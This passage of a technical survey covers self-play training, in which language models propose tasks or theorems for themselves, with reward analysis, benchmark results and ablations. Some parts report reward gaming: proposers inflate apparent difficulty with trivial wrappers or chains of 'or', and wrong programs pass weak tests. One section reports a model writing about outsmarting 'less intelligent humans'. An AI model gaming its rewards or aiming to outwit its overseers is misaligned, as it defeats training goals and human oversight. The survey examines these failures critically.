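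With eight attempts, the largest single payment is 7/8, for a task that the solver gets right exactly once. But the proposer cannot choose the number of successes. It can only choose a task with some underlying solve rate $p$, and chance does the rest. To find the average payment, let $q = 1 - p$ be the chance that one attempt fails. The average of $1 - \hat p$ is $q$. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $q^n$, and in that case the exception takes away a reward of 1. The expected reward is therefore

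$$E[r_{\text{propose}}] = q - q^n$$

The expected reward peaks where its slope, $1 - nq^{n-1}$, is zero, which is at $q = n^{-1/(n-1)}$. For $n = 8$ this gives $q \approx 0.74$, so tasks with a solve rate of about 0.26 get the highest average reward, 0.65. A task with a solve rate of one in eight averages only 0.53, because the solver fails all eight attempts about a third of the time.

The number of attempts changes which difficulty earns the highest expected reward. With two attempts, the expected reward is $q - q^2 = p(1-p)$, which peaks at a solve rate of 0.5. The peak falls to 0.17 with 16 attempts and to 0.06 with 64.

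That last expression also describes, roughly, how much the solver can learn. Imagine that training adjusts a single number $s$, which sets the solve rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Then

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

so a small push to $s$ raises the solve rate most when $p = 0.5$. A real network has billions of adjustable numbers, so this is only a guide. (DeepSeek's rule divides by the spread of the rewards in each group, which turns the signal into $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The peak stays at 0.5.)

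Some other systems reward the proposer most at that point. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) present several of these rewards together in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. In R-Zero, a later system that relies on majority votes, the reward is $1 - 2|\hat p - \tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for repetition. In SPICE, which draws its questions from documents, the reward is highest when the variance of the solver's results is 0.25. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, that variance is $p(1-p)$, so the reward again peaks at 0.5.

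| Solve rate $p$ | Absolute Zero's average reward, 8 attempts | Solver's signal, $p(1-p)$ | R-Zero's reward, without sampling error or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The gap between 0.26 and 0.5 probably matters little, because at 0.26 the solver still gets about three-quarters of the maximum signal. The larger difference is that Absolute Zero rewards a task with a solve rate of 10% almost five times as much as one with a solve rate of 90%, although the solver's signal is the same for both.

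Hard tasks can be worth preferring because a task that the solver usually fails leaves more room for improvement. Such a task also stays useful for longer as the solver gets better, but the Absolute Zero Reasoner benefits little from this because it trains mainly on tasks from the current step and returns to old ones only to fill a batch.

### Why difficulty is only a stand-in

Zhao and colleagues define the ideal reward differently, as the improvement to expect after training on the proposed task. If $J(\theta)$ is the model's performance on everything it should be good at, and $\theta_\tau$ are its weights after training on task $\tau$, the ideal reward would be the expected value of

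$$J(\theta_\tau) - J(\theta)$$

Measuring this directly would require training a copy of the model on each proposed task and then testing the copy, up to 96,000 times. Attempting each task eight times takes much less compute, and the resulting solve rate rules out tasks from which the solver could learn almost nothing. However, it does not show which of the remaining tasks are useful.

A proposer could write a program that scrambles its input with a long chain of arithmetic and returns the remainder after division by four. A solver that cannot follow the arithmetic can guess among the four possible answers and be right 25% of the time. The proposer then earns 0.65 on average, practically the maximum, for a task that teaches the solver only to guess. Python's standard hashing module, which would make such scrambling easy, is banned, but a few lines of ordinary arithmetic would do. Another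 proposer might find one kind of puzzle at the right difficulty and keep writing variations on it. The solve rate on the hundredth variation could still be 0.26 because the solver keeps making careless mistakes, even if the puzzle has no new technique left to teach it.

The team tried to make tasks harder by requiring new programs to use old ones, so that a program $g$ from the buffer would become part of a new program $f(g(x))$. The model often satisfied the requirement by returning $g(x)$ unchanged, which made the task look harder without making it harder to solve. In a milder sign of the same problem, the solver's programs on induction tasks were slightly simpler on average than the proposer's originals. The team takes this to mean that the proposer often makes its code more convoluted than necessary.

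On the other hand, the tasks did not collapse into a single type. Measures of the programs' complexity and variety rose during training, although the reward mentioned neither. Adding explicit rewards for complexity or variety made no significant difference to the results. (Other researchers have tried to get closer to the ideal reward by checking whether a task's training update points in the same direction as an update from the tasks they care about, and systems that invent theorems face much the same choice of reward.)

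### Gains on Qwen and Llama models

Zhao's team trained several open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, including "Coder" versions with extra pretraining on code, and one of Meta's Llama models. They tested each model on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which uses the three puzzle types. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. The table shows scores before and after training; those for the general 14B model are averages of its individual benchmark results.

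| Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | +13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | +3.2 |

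Larger Coder models gained more overall, a trend the team emphasises, but all of it comes from mathematics, since the 14B model gained less on code than the 7B model. The 14B Coder model also started oddly low in mathematics, scoring zero on two years of AIME problems and averaging below the 7B version, so part of its gain may come from ability it already had but did not show. Among the general models, doubling the size added only one point to the gain. The smallest Coder model also seemed to stop improving on the puzzle types themselves after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

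Differences of a point or so mean little here. Each AIME set has 30 problems and the model answers each problem once, so one extra correct answer raises the mathematics average by more than half a point.

Figures for the newer Qwen3 models don't support the trend either. Yu, Liang and colleagues reproduce the SPICE paper's results for Absolute Zero on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The average rose from 41.9 to 46.9 for the 4B base model and from 49.9 to 52.8 for the 8B one, so the larger model gained less. These tests include no programming, and the models and conditions differ, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, a model that already does well on a benchmark probably has less to gain from this kind of practice, whatever its size.

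### Comparison with human-made tasks

The paper's best-known claim is that a model trained without any human-made tasks beat models trained on tens of thousands of them. The 7B Coder model averaged 50.4 after training. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier 7B model that learned from human-made tasks in this way, averaged 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics and science problems.

However, Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5 model. Starting from the same model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 46.8, which was 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero and half a point ahead of SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained on 8,500 human-made mathematics problems. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's 1.8-point lead in the headline comparison is therefore partly due to the choice of starting model. Performing about as well as these systems with no human-made tasks is still a considerable achievement.

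The Absolute Zero Reasoner's result looks better among models that began as Qwen2.5-Coder. Its overall average was 50.4, while two AceCoder models trained on 22,000 coding tasks averaged 42.4 and 44.3. The gap was much smaller on code alone, where the Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 61.6 and the AceCoder models scored 57.3 and 60.0. Most of the Absolute Zero Reasoner's advantage was in mathematics, which neither approach trained directly.

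This transfer from code to mathematics is surprisingly large. Six models that trained on human-made coding tasks gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics, while the two 7B versions of the Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 10.9 and 15.2. Four of the six had less room to improve because they started from Qwen's instruction-tuned model, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics. But the two AceCoder models that started from Qwen2.5-Coder gained only 3.6 and 4.6, so a gap remains in a fairer comparison. Direct practice is still better for mathematics. The strongest model that trained mainly on human-made mathematics problems averaged 45.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, against 39.1 for the 7B Coder version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

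Zhao and colleagues interpret the transfer as evidence of general reasoning skill. Tracing a program line by line, or trying inputs until the output matches, resembles working through a mathematics problem. The model's answers also grew longer during training, most of all on abduction tasks, where it learned to test and reject guesses. But the training may also have drawn out mathematical ability that the base models already had from pretraining. The general 7B model scored 46.8, against 46.7 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, so ordinary training after pretraining could bring out about as much. The paper also cites work in which reinforcement learning on a single human-written example nearly matched the results of using thousands. In the board-game experiments by Molfetta and colleagues, little of the mathematics gain depended on search, which also suggests that training drew out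 existing ability. The models may still have learned new skills, but a gain on mathematics benchmarks is weak evidence that they did.

The Llama result fits this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 3.4 in mathematics before training, so it may have had less ability to draw out. Its overall average rose by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 points under SimpleRL-Zoo, which uses human-made tasks. A weak model also writes less useful tasks and solves fewer of them.

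### Which parts of the loop matter

The team removed one part of the system at a time and retrained the general 7B model to see what each part contributes.

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Proposer sees no earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
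| No training for the proposer role | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training the proposer added only 1.4 points to the full system's 7.0-point gain. In the version without it, the current model still wrote varied programs as tasks and Python supplied the correct answers, but no reward pushed the model towards a particular difficulty. This version gained 5.6 points. The team says that proposer training "may not be the most critical factor for now", and suggests that the two roles may interfere with each other because they share weights. The small gain from proposer training limits how much the choice between a peak at 0.26 and one at 0.5 could have mattered in this experiment.

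In AlphaZero, by contrast, the opponent's improvement keeps the games at the right level. The Absolute Zero Reasoner may not have trained for long enough to need a similar mechanism. If most of the tasks the model writes in 500 steps are already usefully difficult, a reward for better-chosen tasks has little to add. The reward might matter more in a longer run, once the solver has mastered the tasks that the model writes without it. The ablations cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

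Variety seems to matter more than precise difficulty. The proposer sees earlier examples so that it can avoid repeating them. Removing those examples lowered the score by three points, more than twice the drop from leaving the proposer untrained. The team also saw signs of a possible collapse when they favoured recent tasks as examples over a uniform sample from the whole buffer.

The proposer sometimes wrote comments explaining what its program does, and sometimes defined variables that leaked the answer. Removing the comments to make the tasks cleaner caused a significant drop in performance, and removing the variables caused a noticeable one. The team suggests that comments act as hints that let the solver succeed on tasks otherwise out of reach, much as showing the correct answer did in STaR. Removing the variables may also have hurt performance because the proposer was rewarded after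 the removal, based on programs that differed from the ones it had written. The final system keeps both comments and variables, so the solve rate of some tasks depends on how much the proposer reveals.

### A worrying line of reasoning

At step 132 of the Llama run, the model wrote a plan for a new task that called for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They saw several similarly disturbing passages from the Llama model and argue that such systems still need human oversight.

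Some of this has a harmless explanation. The model, acting as the proposer, was prompted to write a puzzle that would challenge a "test subject", and the prompt described the puzzle as an IQ test. Its reward was also higher when the solver failed more often, as long as the solver succeeded at least once. A plan to outsmart whoever attempts the puzzle is therefore close to the behavior that the training encouraged, and a single passage from a weak 8B model is poor evidence of a lasting goal. But the remark about less intelligent humans went beyond the prompt, and the automatic checks would not have caught it, because they test only whether the program runs, avoids the banned modules and gives the same output twice.

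## Inventing and proving theorems

A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm a claim about infinitely many inputs at once, whereas a Python interpreter can confirm what a program returns for one input. Proof assistants are the closest thing language models have to the rules of Go, so researchers have come nearest to rebuilding AlphaZero's loop in mathematics. In their version, a proposer (called the conjecturer in most of the papers) invents theorems and a prover tries to prove them.

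### What Lean does not check

Lean always returns the same result for the same proof, and a prover can't pass with a lucky final answer, as GPT-J could in STaR. Lean also makes tasks easy to invent. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a proposer of coding problems would also have to write unit tests, whereas a proposer of theorems writes only the statement, because Lean can check any attempted proof. But checking a proof takes more computation than scoring a Go board. The paper's runs used up to 128 parallel checking jobs, each with 33 processor threads, and gave up on any proof that took more than 200 seconds to check.

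A finished game of Go always has a result, but a failed search for a proof doesn't show whether the statement is false or is true and too hard for this prover. Trying to prove the negation sometimes resolves the question, though a weak prover will often fail at both.

The bigger difference is that a valid proof can be a waste of time, whereas winning is the whole point of a game of Go. For example, the statement "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, or 1 + 1 = 2" begins with Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. The whole statement has a trivial proof, because an "or" statement is true if either half is. Lean would accept that proof, and a proposer could generate thousands of similar statements, so something other than the proof checker has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

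### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof starts from problems that people wrote. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agent modelled on AlphaZero that learns to find Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. Machine translation into Lean supplied 80 million statements for it to practise on, according to Nature Asia (2025). That is about 20,000 times as many as Wu and colleagues translated for Isabelle in 2022.

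AlphaProof trains on invented problems only when it fails to solve a target problem and its solve rate stays at or near zero. It then generates millions of variants of that problem and trains on them, a method Hubert and colleagues call Test-Time RL. A variant might be a special case or a weaker version of the claim, and the system will be able to solve some of them. As Bailey and colleagues describe the method, a fixed Gemini model writes the variants, so it isn't updated based on which ones helped.

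At the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2024) called this the first AI result at the level of a silver medallist. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem in the competition, according to a summary by Particle News. The team acknowledged limits on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia. Other systems have since reached gold-medal level, as Chen and Li note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026).

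### Minimo

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and three colleagues published in 2024, starts with an untrained network and the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic or group theory. The network writes conjectures, which replace human-written problems, and guides a tree search for their proofs.

An untrained language model would almost never write a meaningful statement. Minimo avoids this through constrained decoding, which at each point allows only symbols that keep the statement well formed, so even random output is a grammatical conjecture. Dong and Ma (2025) write in *STP* that Minimo works in a simplified setting with a finite set of possible proof steps, whereas Lean allows infinitely many. A blind search can therefore find some proofs by chance, much as two random Go players always produce a winner.

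This makes Minimo the most similar to AlphaZero among these systems, but it works in a small domain. It ran for only five rounds, and its restricted language rules out a direct comparison on Lean benchmarks such as miniF2F. It also had trouble almost immediately with producing conjectures worth proving. Chen and Li report that its conjectures became longer and more complicated rather than deeper.

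### STP: conjectures that are barely provable

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) appeared in February 2025. They wanted self-play to work directly in Lean and Isabelle, so they started with pretrained models.

They had measured how badly expert iteration can run dry. In one Isabelle run, the prover had solved 11.4% of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems translated from ordinary language, and about 79,000 statements remained. It attempted each of them 32 times. Of those 2.5 million attempts, 131 succeeded, or about one in 19,000. STP adds a proposer to supply easier practice:

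1. The proposer sees a theorem that the prover has already proved, together with the proof and one lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It writes a related conjecture.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved LeanWorkbook statement. There are never more conjectures than unproved statements, so at least half the attempts go to the original problems.
3. Lean or Isabelle checks the attempts, and the prover trains on the correct proofs.
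4. The proposer trains on those of its own conjectures that the prover could barely prove, meaning that the solve rate was above 0 and no higher than 1/4. The proof must also use the lemma from step 1.

With 32 attempts, a conjecture counts as "barely provable" if the prover succeeds between one and eight times. A conjecture with a true solve rate of 10% passes this test 96% of the time. One with a solve rate of 50% passes less than 0.5% of the time, and one with a solve rate of 1% passes about 27% of the time, because the prover usually fails all 32 attempts. The Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards its proposer on a sliding scale, while STP either keeps or discards each conjecture. STP's proposer is also trained by expert iteration, with "barely provable" as the filter instead of "correct".

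Selecting conjectures only for a low solve rate would favour ugly statements, so Dong and Ma added a heuristic elegance filter to remove artificially complicated ones. They also designed the selection to keep the rest varied and relevant. Some human taste had already influenced the model before self-play, when they fine-tuned it on libraries of human-written proofs. They used pairs of theorems from the same file that rely on the same lemma, and trained the model to write the second theorem from the first.

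STP's main Lean run started from a DeepSeek prover that had already been trained with expert iteration. It lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. By the end, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the previous best system, which used expert iteration alone. The two systems started from different models, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But STP also outperformed expert iteration when both started from the same model and made the same number of attempts per round.

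The 28.5% understates STP's success because many of the statements in LeanWorkbook are unprovable. In some cases, the original problem already lacked an assumption before translation. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and judged only seven to be provable. If that share is typical, about 53% of LeanWorkbook is provable, and STP had proved roughly half of the provable statements. The sample is small, though, and Dong and Ma's own range for the provable share is 38.7% to 68.5%.

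The table compares the final model with the one DeepSeek itself trained from the same starting model, and with a later open-weight prover. The first two had 3,200 attempts per problem, and the later prover had 32.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL (2024) | STP (February 2025) | OProver-32B (later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, high-school level | 54.9% | 65.0% | 93.3% |
| ProofNet, university level | 22.0% | 23.9% | 33.2% |
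| PutnamBench, undergraduate competition | – | 8 of 644 (1.2%) | 11.3% |

STP had a large advantage on school mathematics but only a slight one on university mathematics. The best earlier system had solved six problems on PutnamBench. To test whether the conjectures were useful beyond LeanWorkbook, Dong and Ma included proofs of the conjectures in a final round of training. This added two to three points on miniF2F and ProofNet, compared with training only on proofs of LeanWorkbook statements.

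OProver's figures, which come from a model card on AlphaNeural, leave little room for improvement on miniF2F, although each of its 32 attempts can include several rounds of corrections in response to Lean's error messages. The 11.3% on PutnamBench is the best score among open-weight models that write whole proofs, but the strongest systems use more elaborate agents. The most advanced work is now in research mathematics, where AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026. The Lean project's leaderboard for AI formalisation includes the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl proved. A newer benchmark, *Live Lean Triathlon*, is due to add new statements every six months.

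Dong and Ma chose three conjectures from the last round to show the quality of what was generated. One extended the fact that $1+x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 to $(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1+x^n$. Another started from the fact that $n-1$ divides $n^k-1$ and stated that dividing $x^n-1$ by $x-1$ leaves a remainder of at most 1, though the remainder is always zero. The third generalised the sum of a geometric series from one particular number to any $a$ with $0 < a \le 1$, a condition the theorem doesn't need. These are decent exercises for a prover, but mathematicians are unlikely to want any of them. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tended to settle on a few topics however diverse the starting theorems were, and its training was unstable.

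### Self-Guided Self-Play

In April 2026, Bailey's team, which includes Dong and Ma, published Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), a successor built for much longer runs. They took machine-translated problems and removed those that existing provers solved easily, along with as many false ones as they could detect. This left a fixed set of 3,323 problems, and they tested how many a prover with 7 billion parameters could eventually solve.

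SGS gives the proposer a goal. STP starts each conjecture from a theorem that the prover has already proved, while SGS shows the proposer a problem that the prover has not solved and asks for a simpler lemma that would help. A third role, the Guide, then grades the lemma. All three roles start from the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The prover and the proposer then train separately, and the Guide stays fixed. The proposer's reward is a product:

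$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is Absolute Zero's reward, $1-\hat p$ over eight attempts, except that the easiest 30% of conjectures in each batch also earn zero. The Guide's part is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\bigr)$$

Relevance to the target is scored from 0 to 5 and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the conjecture has premises it doesn't need. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero, so a conjecture that strings together unrelated claims with "or" earns nothing, whatever its difficulty. A lemma that is directly useful (relevance 4), with a simple conclusion and no unneeded premises, scores 7. If the prover succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25.

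The rubric gives a copy of the target zero for relevance, but a tidy copy still gets 3 points from the other two terms. Multiplying by $R_{\text{solve}}$ mostly cancels these points, because $R_{\text{solve}}$ is zero for a target the prover can't yet solve.

#### Results of the long run

The main run passed through the problem set more than 230 times. To compare methods beyond the point where training stopped, the team fitted a curve to the share of problems proved at least once after $C$ attempts:

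$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the share at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how sharply it rises. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 7% higher than for the best reinforcement learning without a proposer that the team could find. On the same problems, SGS trailed STP at first and overtook it after about a million attempts.

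After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the problems than the 671B model from the same family proves with four attempts per problem. The comparison favors the 7B model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and had trained on its successes.

A better sign is that SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that plain reinforcement learning failed to prove in 4 million attempts. SGS had twice as many attempts, 8 million, and a second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably have proved a few of these problems by luck. Still, SGS made progress on them throughout training, as we would expect if the lemmas work as stepping stones. The team also found that the prover trained on more of a target's lemmas as it got closer to solving that target. That fits the same explanation, although a prover that was improving generally would produce a similar pattern.

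#### How the proposer goes wrong

The team then took SGS apart.

| Version | Fitted ceiling | What happened to the conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | 67.1% | Stayed about as long and as simple as the original problems |
| No Guide | 65.5% | Turned into long chains of "or" |
| Proposer that never trains | Lower than without the Guide, higher than with no proposer | The prover soon mastered them |
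| Proposer that never sees the targets, and no Guide | No better than with no proposer | Suitably hard, but no help with the targets |

After about 4 million attempts without the Guide, the proposer began producing many more conjectures that the prover could learn from, but proving more of them didn't help it solve the target problems. The share of conjectures whose conclusions contained an "or" rose from under 10% to nearly all of them, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length. Proving any one claim in a chain joined by "or" proves the whole chain, so one easy claim is enough. The prover sometimes finds that claim and sometimes doesn't, which probably kept the solve rate low but above zero, where the reward is highest.

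The Guide's measured contribution is small, at 1.6 points, and the team treats differences below 1.1 as doubtful. But SGS was ahead throughout the run, so the benefit is probably real. Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more than the Guide.

The Guide's standards also came partly from the researchers. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the conjectures, noted what was wrong with them and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those faults. The rubric explicitly lists chains of "or", so it is unsurprising that full SGS produced few of them. A proposer trained for even longer might find a fault that the rubric doesn't list. The team expects that harder problems will require a Guide that learns which conjectures helped.

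The version with a fixed proposer uses the arrangement that Bailey and colleagues attribute to AlphaProof's Test-Time RL. It helped until the prover had learned most of what that proposer could write. AlphaProof generates millions of variants of a single problem, so its prover may not run out of things to learn in the same way.

The prover's training can also leave the proposer without reward. The team tried a training rule called CISPO, which, like DeepSeek's rule, scores each attempt against the others in its group. Under CISPO, the prover's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell quickly. Eight near-identical attempts tend to all succeed or all fail, so most solve rates moved to 0 or 1 and the proposer received no reward. SGS with CISPO ended no higher than CISPO alone. The rule that worked trains only on correct proofs of problems that the prover solves at most half the time.

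### When the number of theorems grows exponentially

Chen and Li published a theoretical account of these loops in June 2026. They picture all theorems as a graph, with links between theorems that are about equally hard for any prover of the type in question. The proposer takes a random walk, moving from a theorem it has to a randomly chosen neighbour. Let $p_0$ be a fixed solve rate that counts as knowing a theorem. The result rests on five assumptions:

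1. **A start.** The loop begins with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known, such as elementary-school problems.
2. **Learning.** Given enough proved theorems from some distribution, training produces a prover that solves all but a small share $\epsilon$ of that distribution at a rate of at least $p_0$.
3. **Continuity.** For every prover, the solve rates of two linked theorems differ by at most $p_0/2$.
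4. **Access.** The proposer can find all the neighbours of any theorem.
5. **Connection.** The graph is infinite, each theorem has finitely many links, and there is a constant $\kappa$ such that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fraction $1/\kappa$ of the link-ends in the set belong to links that lead out of it. (This is the version for a proposer that picks all neighbours with equal probability.)

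If the prover solves a theorem at a rate of $p_0$, it solves each neighbour at a rate of at least $p_0/2$. A reasonable number of attempts then yields a proof of the neighbour, the prover trains on the new proofs, its solve rate on them rises to $p_0$, and the loop can take another step. Chen and Li prove that after $t$ rounds the number of theorems the prover knows is, with high probability, at least

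$$K\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}$$

where $K$ depends on the starting set, the graph and $\epsilon$. As long as $\epsilon < 1/(2\kappa^2)$, the fraction in brackets is greater than 1 and the guaranteed number grows exponentially.

For example, the theorems might form an infinite tree in which each has three links. A set of $n$ theorems then has $3n$ link-ends. At most $n-1$ links can run inside the set, using two ends each, so at least $n+2$ links lead out. That is more than a third of the total, which gives $\kappa = 3$. With $\epsilon = 1\%$, the guaranteed number of theorems grows by about 10% a round and doubles every seven or eight rounds. If the theorems formed a single line instead, a run of $n$ of them would have only two links leading out, so no $\kappa$ would work for every $n$, and the loop would gain at most two theorems a round.

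The assumptions are strong. Continuity requires neighbouring theorems to be so alike that they are about equally hard for any prover, and the connection assumption requires every set of theorems, however large, to have enough of these close neighbours outside it. Nobody has shown that the theorems of Lean form such a graph. In Chen and Li's worked example, each problem is to find an unknown exponent, and two problems are linked when their answers differ by one. These links form a ring, where progress is as slow as on the line. The learning assumption also requires the same number of training examples to be enough in every round, even as the theorems spread out and the network stays the same size.

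#### Count and depth

Even if all five assumptions hold, the loop might never prove anything deep. Each round multiplies the number of theorems within reach but takes the proposer only one link further from its starting point. In the tree, about 3 million theorems lie within 20 links of any starting point. The loop could in principle prove all of them in 20 rounds and still be no more than 20 small steps from where it began.

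The new theorems need not contain new ideas either. Allowing one more digit in each number of a two-number sum gives about 100 times as many sums, and a prover that can add will handle them all. Chen and Li give increasingly complex arithmetic as an example of growth that would count in full under their theorem. The proposer in their model also works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to get "X implies Z", which is an ordinary way for mathematics to get deeper. The SGS proposer that never saw the targets is a practical example of how new theorems can fail to help, since it supplied plenty of provable conjectures but the prover solved no more of the target problems.

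Chen and Li therefore propose maximising a second quantity, the number of theorems within a few links of one the prover can already prove. The prover might be able to prove these nearby theorems by reducing them to familiar ones in a few steps. Six theorems split between two clusters have many more neighbours than six in one tight cluster, so a prover that can prove the split set covers more diverse mathematics with the same number of theorems. To estimate diversity from the training set, Chen and Li take short random walks along the links from every theorem in it and measure how widely the endpoints spread over the graph. Diversity is low if the walks keep ending at the same few theorems.

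Chen and Li's improved proposer weights the neighbours of each theorem to make that spread as wide as possible, so it favours links that lead out of a cluster. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 theorems, all linked to one another, and each theorem also has one link to each of three other clusters. A plain random walk leaves its cluster on 0.3% of steps, and the improved walk leaves on roughly 75%. The proof concerns an idealised graph, and a real proposer would first have to learn which theorems are close together. They suggest training a network to place theorems near each other if short random walks connect them.

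### Learning which theorems are interesting

Spread is a crude substitute for how interesting a result is, and the Guide in SGS can only score a lemma by its usefulness for a given target. People have been trying to program a more general measure of interest for about 50 years. AM, a program from 1977, explored set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written rules of thumb. HR, from 2000, scored its inventions with a few simple formulas, including one based on how few steps it took to construct a concept.

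In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the formula for interestingness. In their environment, FERMAT, a program starts with a few definitions and builds new ones by fixed rules. For example, applying "there exists" to multiplication gives "there exists a $z$ such that $y = x \times z$", which is the definition of "$x$ divides $y$". Other rules turn definitions into conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle. Minimo, by contrast, works only with its initial definitions.

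The number of possible definitions becomes very large within a few steps, so the program needs a score to choose what to develop next. Each candidate score is a short piece of Python. GPT-4o-mini writes variations on the best candidates so far, and each variation guides a series of 60-second explorations. The candidates whose explorations rediscover the most entries on a list of known mathematics go on to the next round. The number theory list has 180 concepts and statements from an introductory textbook, and the list for arithmetic in a finite field with 27 elements has 67 entries. The team compared FunSearch, an existing method of this kind, with their own EvoAbstract, which also saves useful subroutines for later candidates.

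| Average number of entries rediscovered | Starting from zero and "next number" | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's best formula (fewest construction steps) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o's formulas, without evolution | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Learning clearly helped, most of all when the program already had basic arithmetic. The last two rows report the best formula from each run, which slightly inflates their scores, but the best of 64 formulas that GPT-4o wrote without evolution still scored only 9.5 when starting from basic arithmetic. EvoAbstract's small lead in that column is not meaningful, because its results varied enormously from run to run. GPT-4o's poor average suggests that simply asking a model what is interesting may not work well. Its formulas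 tended to reward elaborate constructions and links between concepts, which led the search away from textbook material.

An item counts as "interesting" here if it appears in a textbook or on a similar list that the team compiled. The formulas therefore evolve to match human choices, and the test gives no credit for a good concept missing from the list. The best formulas overrate equality, which fills the theory with redundant statements, and they lead to few of the listed conjectures. Starting from basic arithmetic, the program does reach the definition of a prime number, on which much of the later theory depends, but by then it has accumulated so many other items that they crowd out the useful next steps with primes.

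## Self-set tasks for software work and computer agents

The Absolute Zero Reasoner's puzzles are short programs, and a theorem is a single statement, but fixing a bug in a real software project can take dozens of steps. The programmer looks for the relevant files, runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. An agent is a language model that works this way, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one.

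Each task that a proposer sets for an agent needs an instruction, a check on the result, and a starting state, such as a copy of a software project or a shop's customer database. A weak check will accept wrong work. Even with a good check, the agent may almost never succeed at a long task because there are so many chances to fail, and each attempt uses far more computation than an attempt at a puzzle.

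### Specifications instead of tests

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run a program on a few chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how an incorrect program can pass. The task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the only test is that the program answers "true" for 3. A program that answers "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else will pass, and the solver would train on it.

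Their proposer instead writes formal specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the Rust language. A specification defines the allowed inputs and the conditions the output must meet. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the conditions are that no number in the list exceeds the result and that some number in the list equals it. The solver writes the program and any hints Verus needs for a proof, and Verus accepts the program only if it can prove that both conditions hold for every allowed input.

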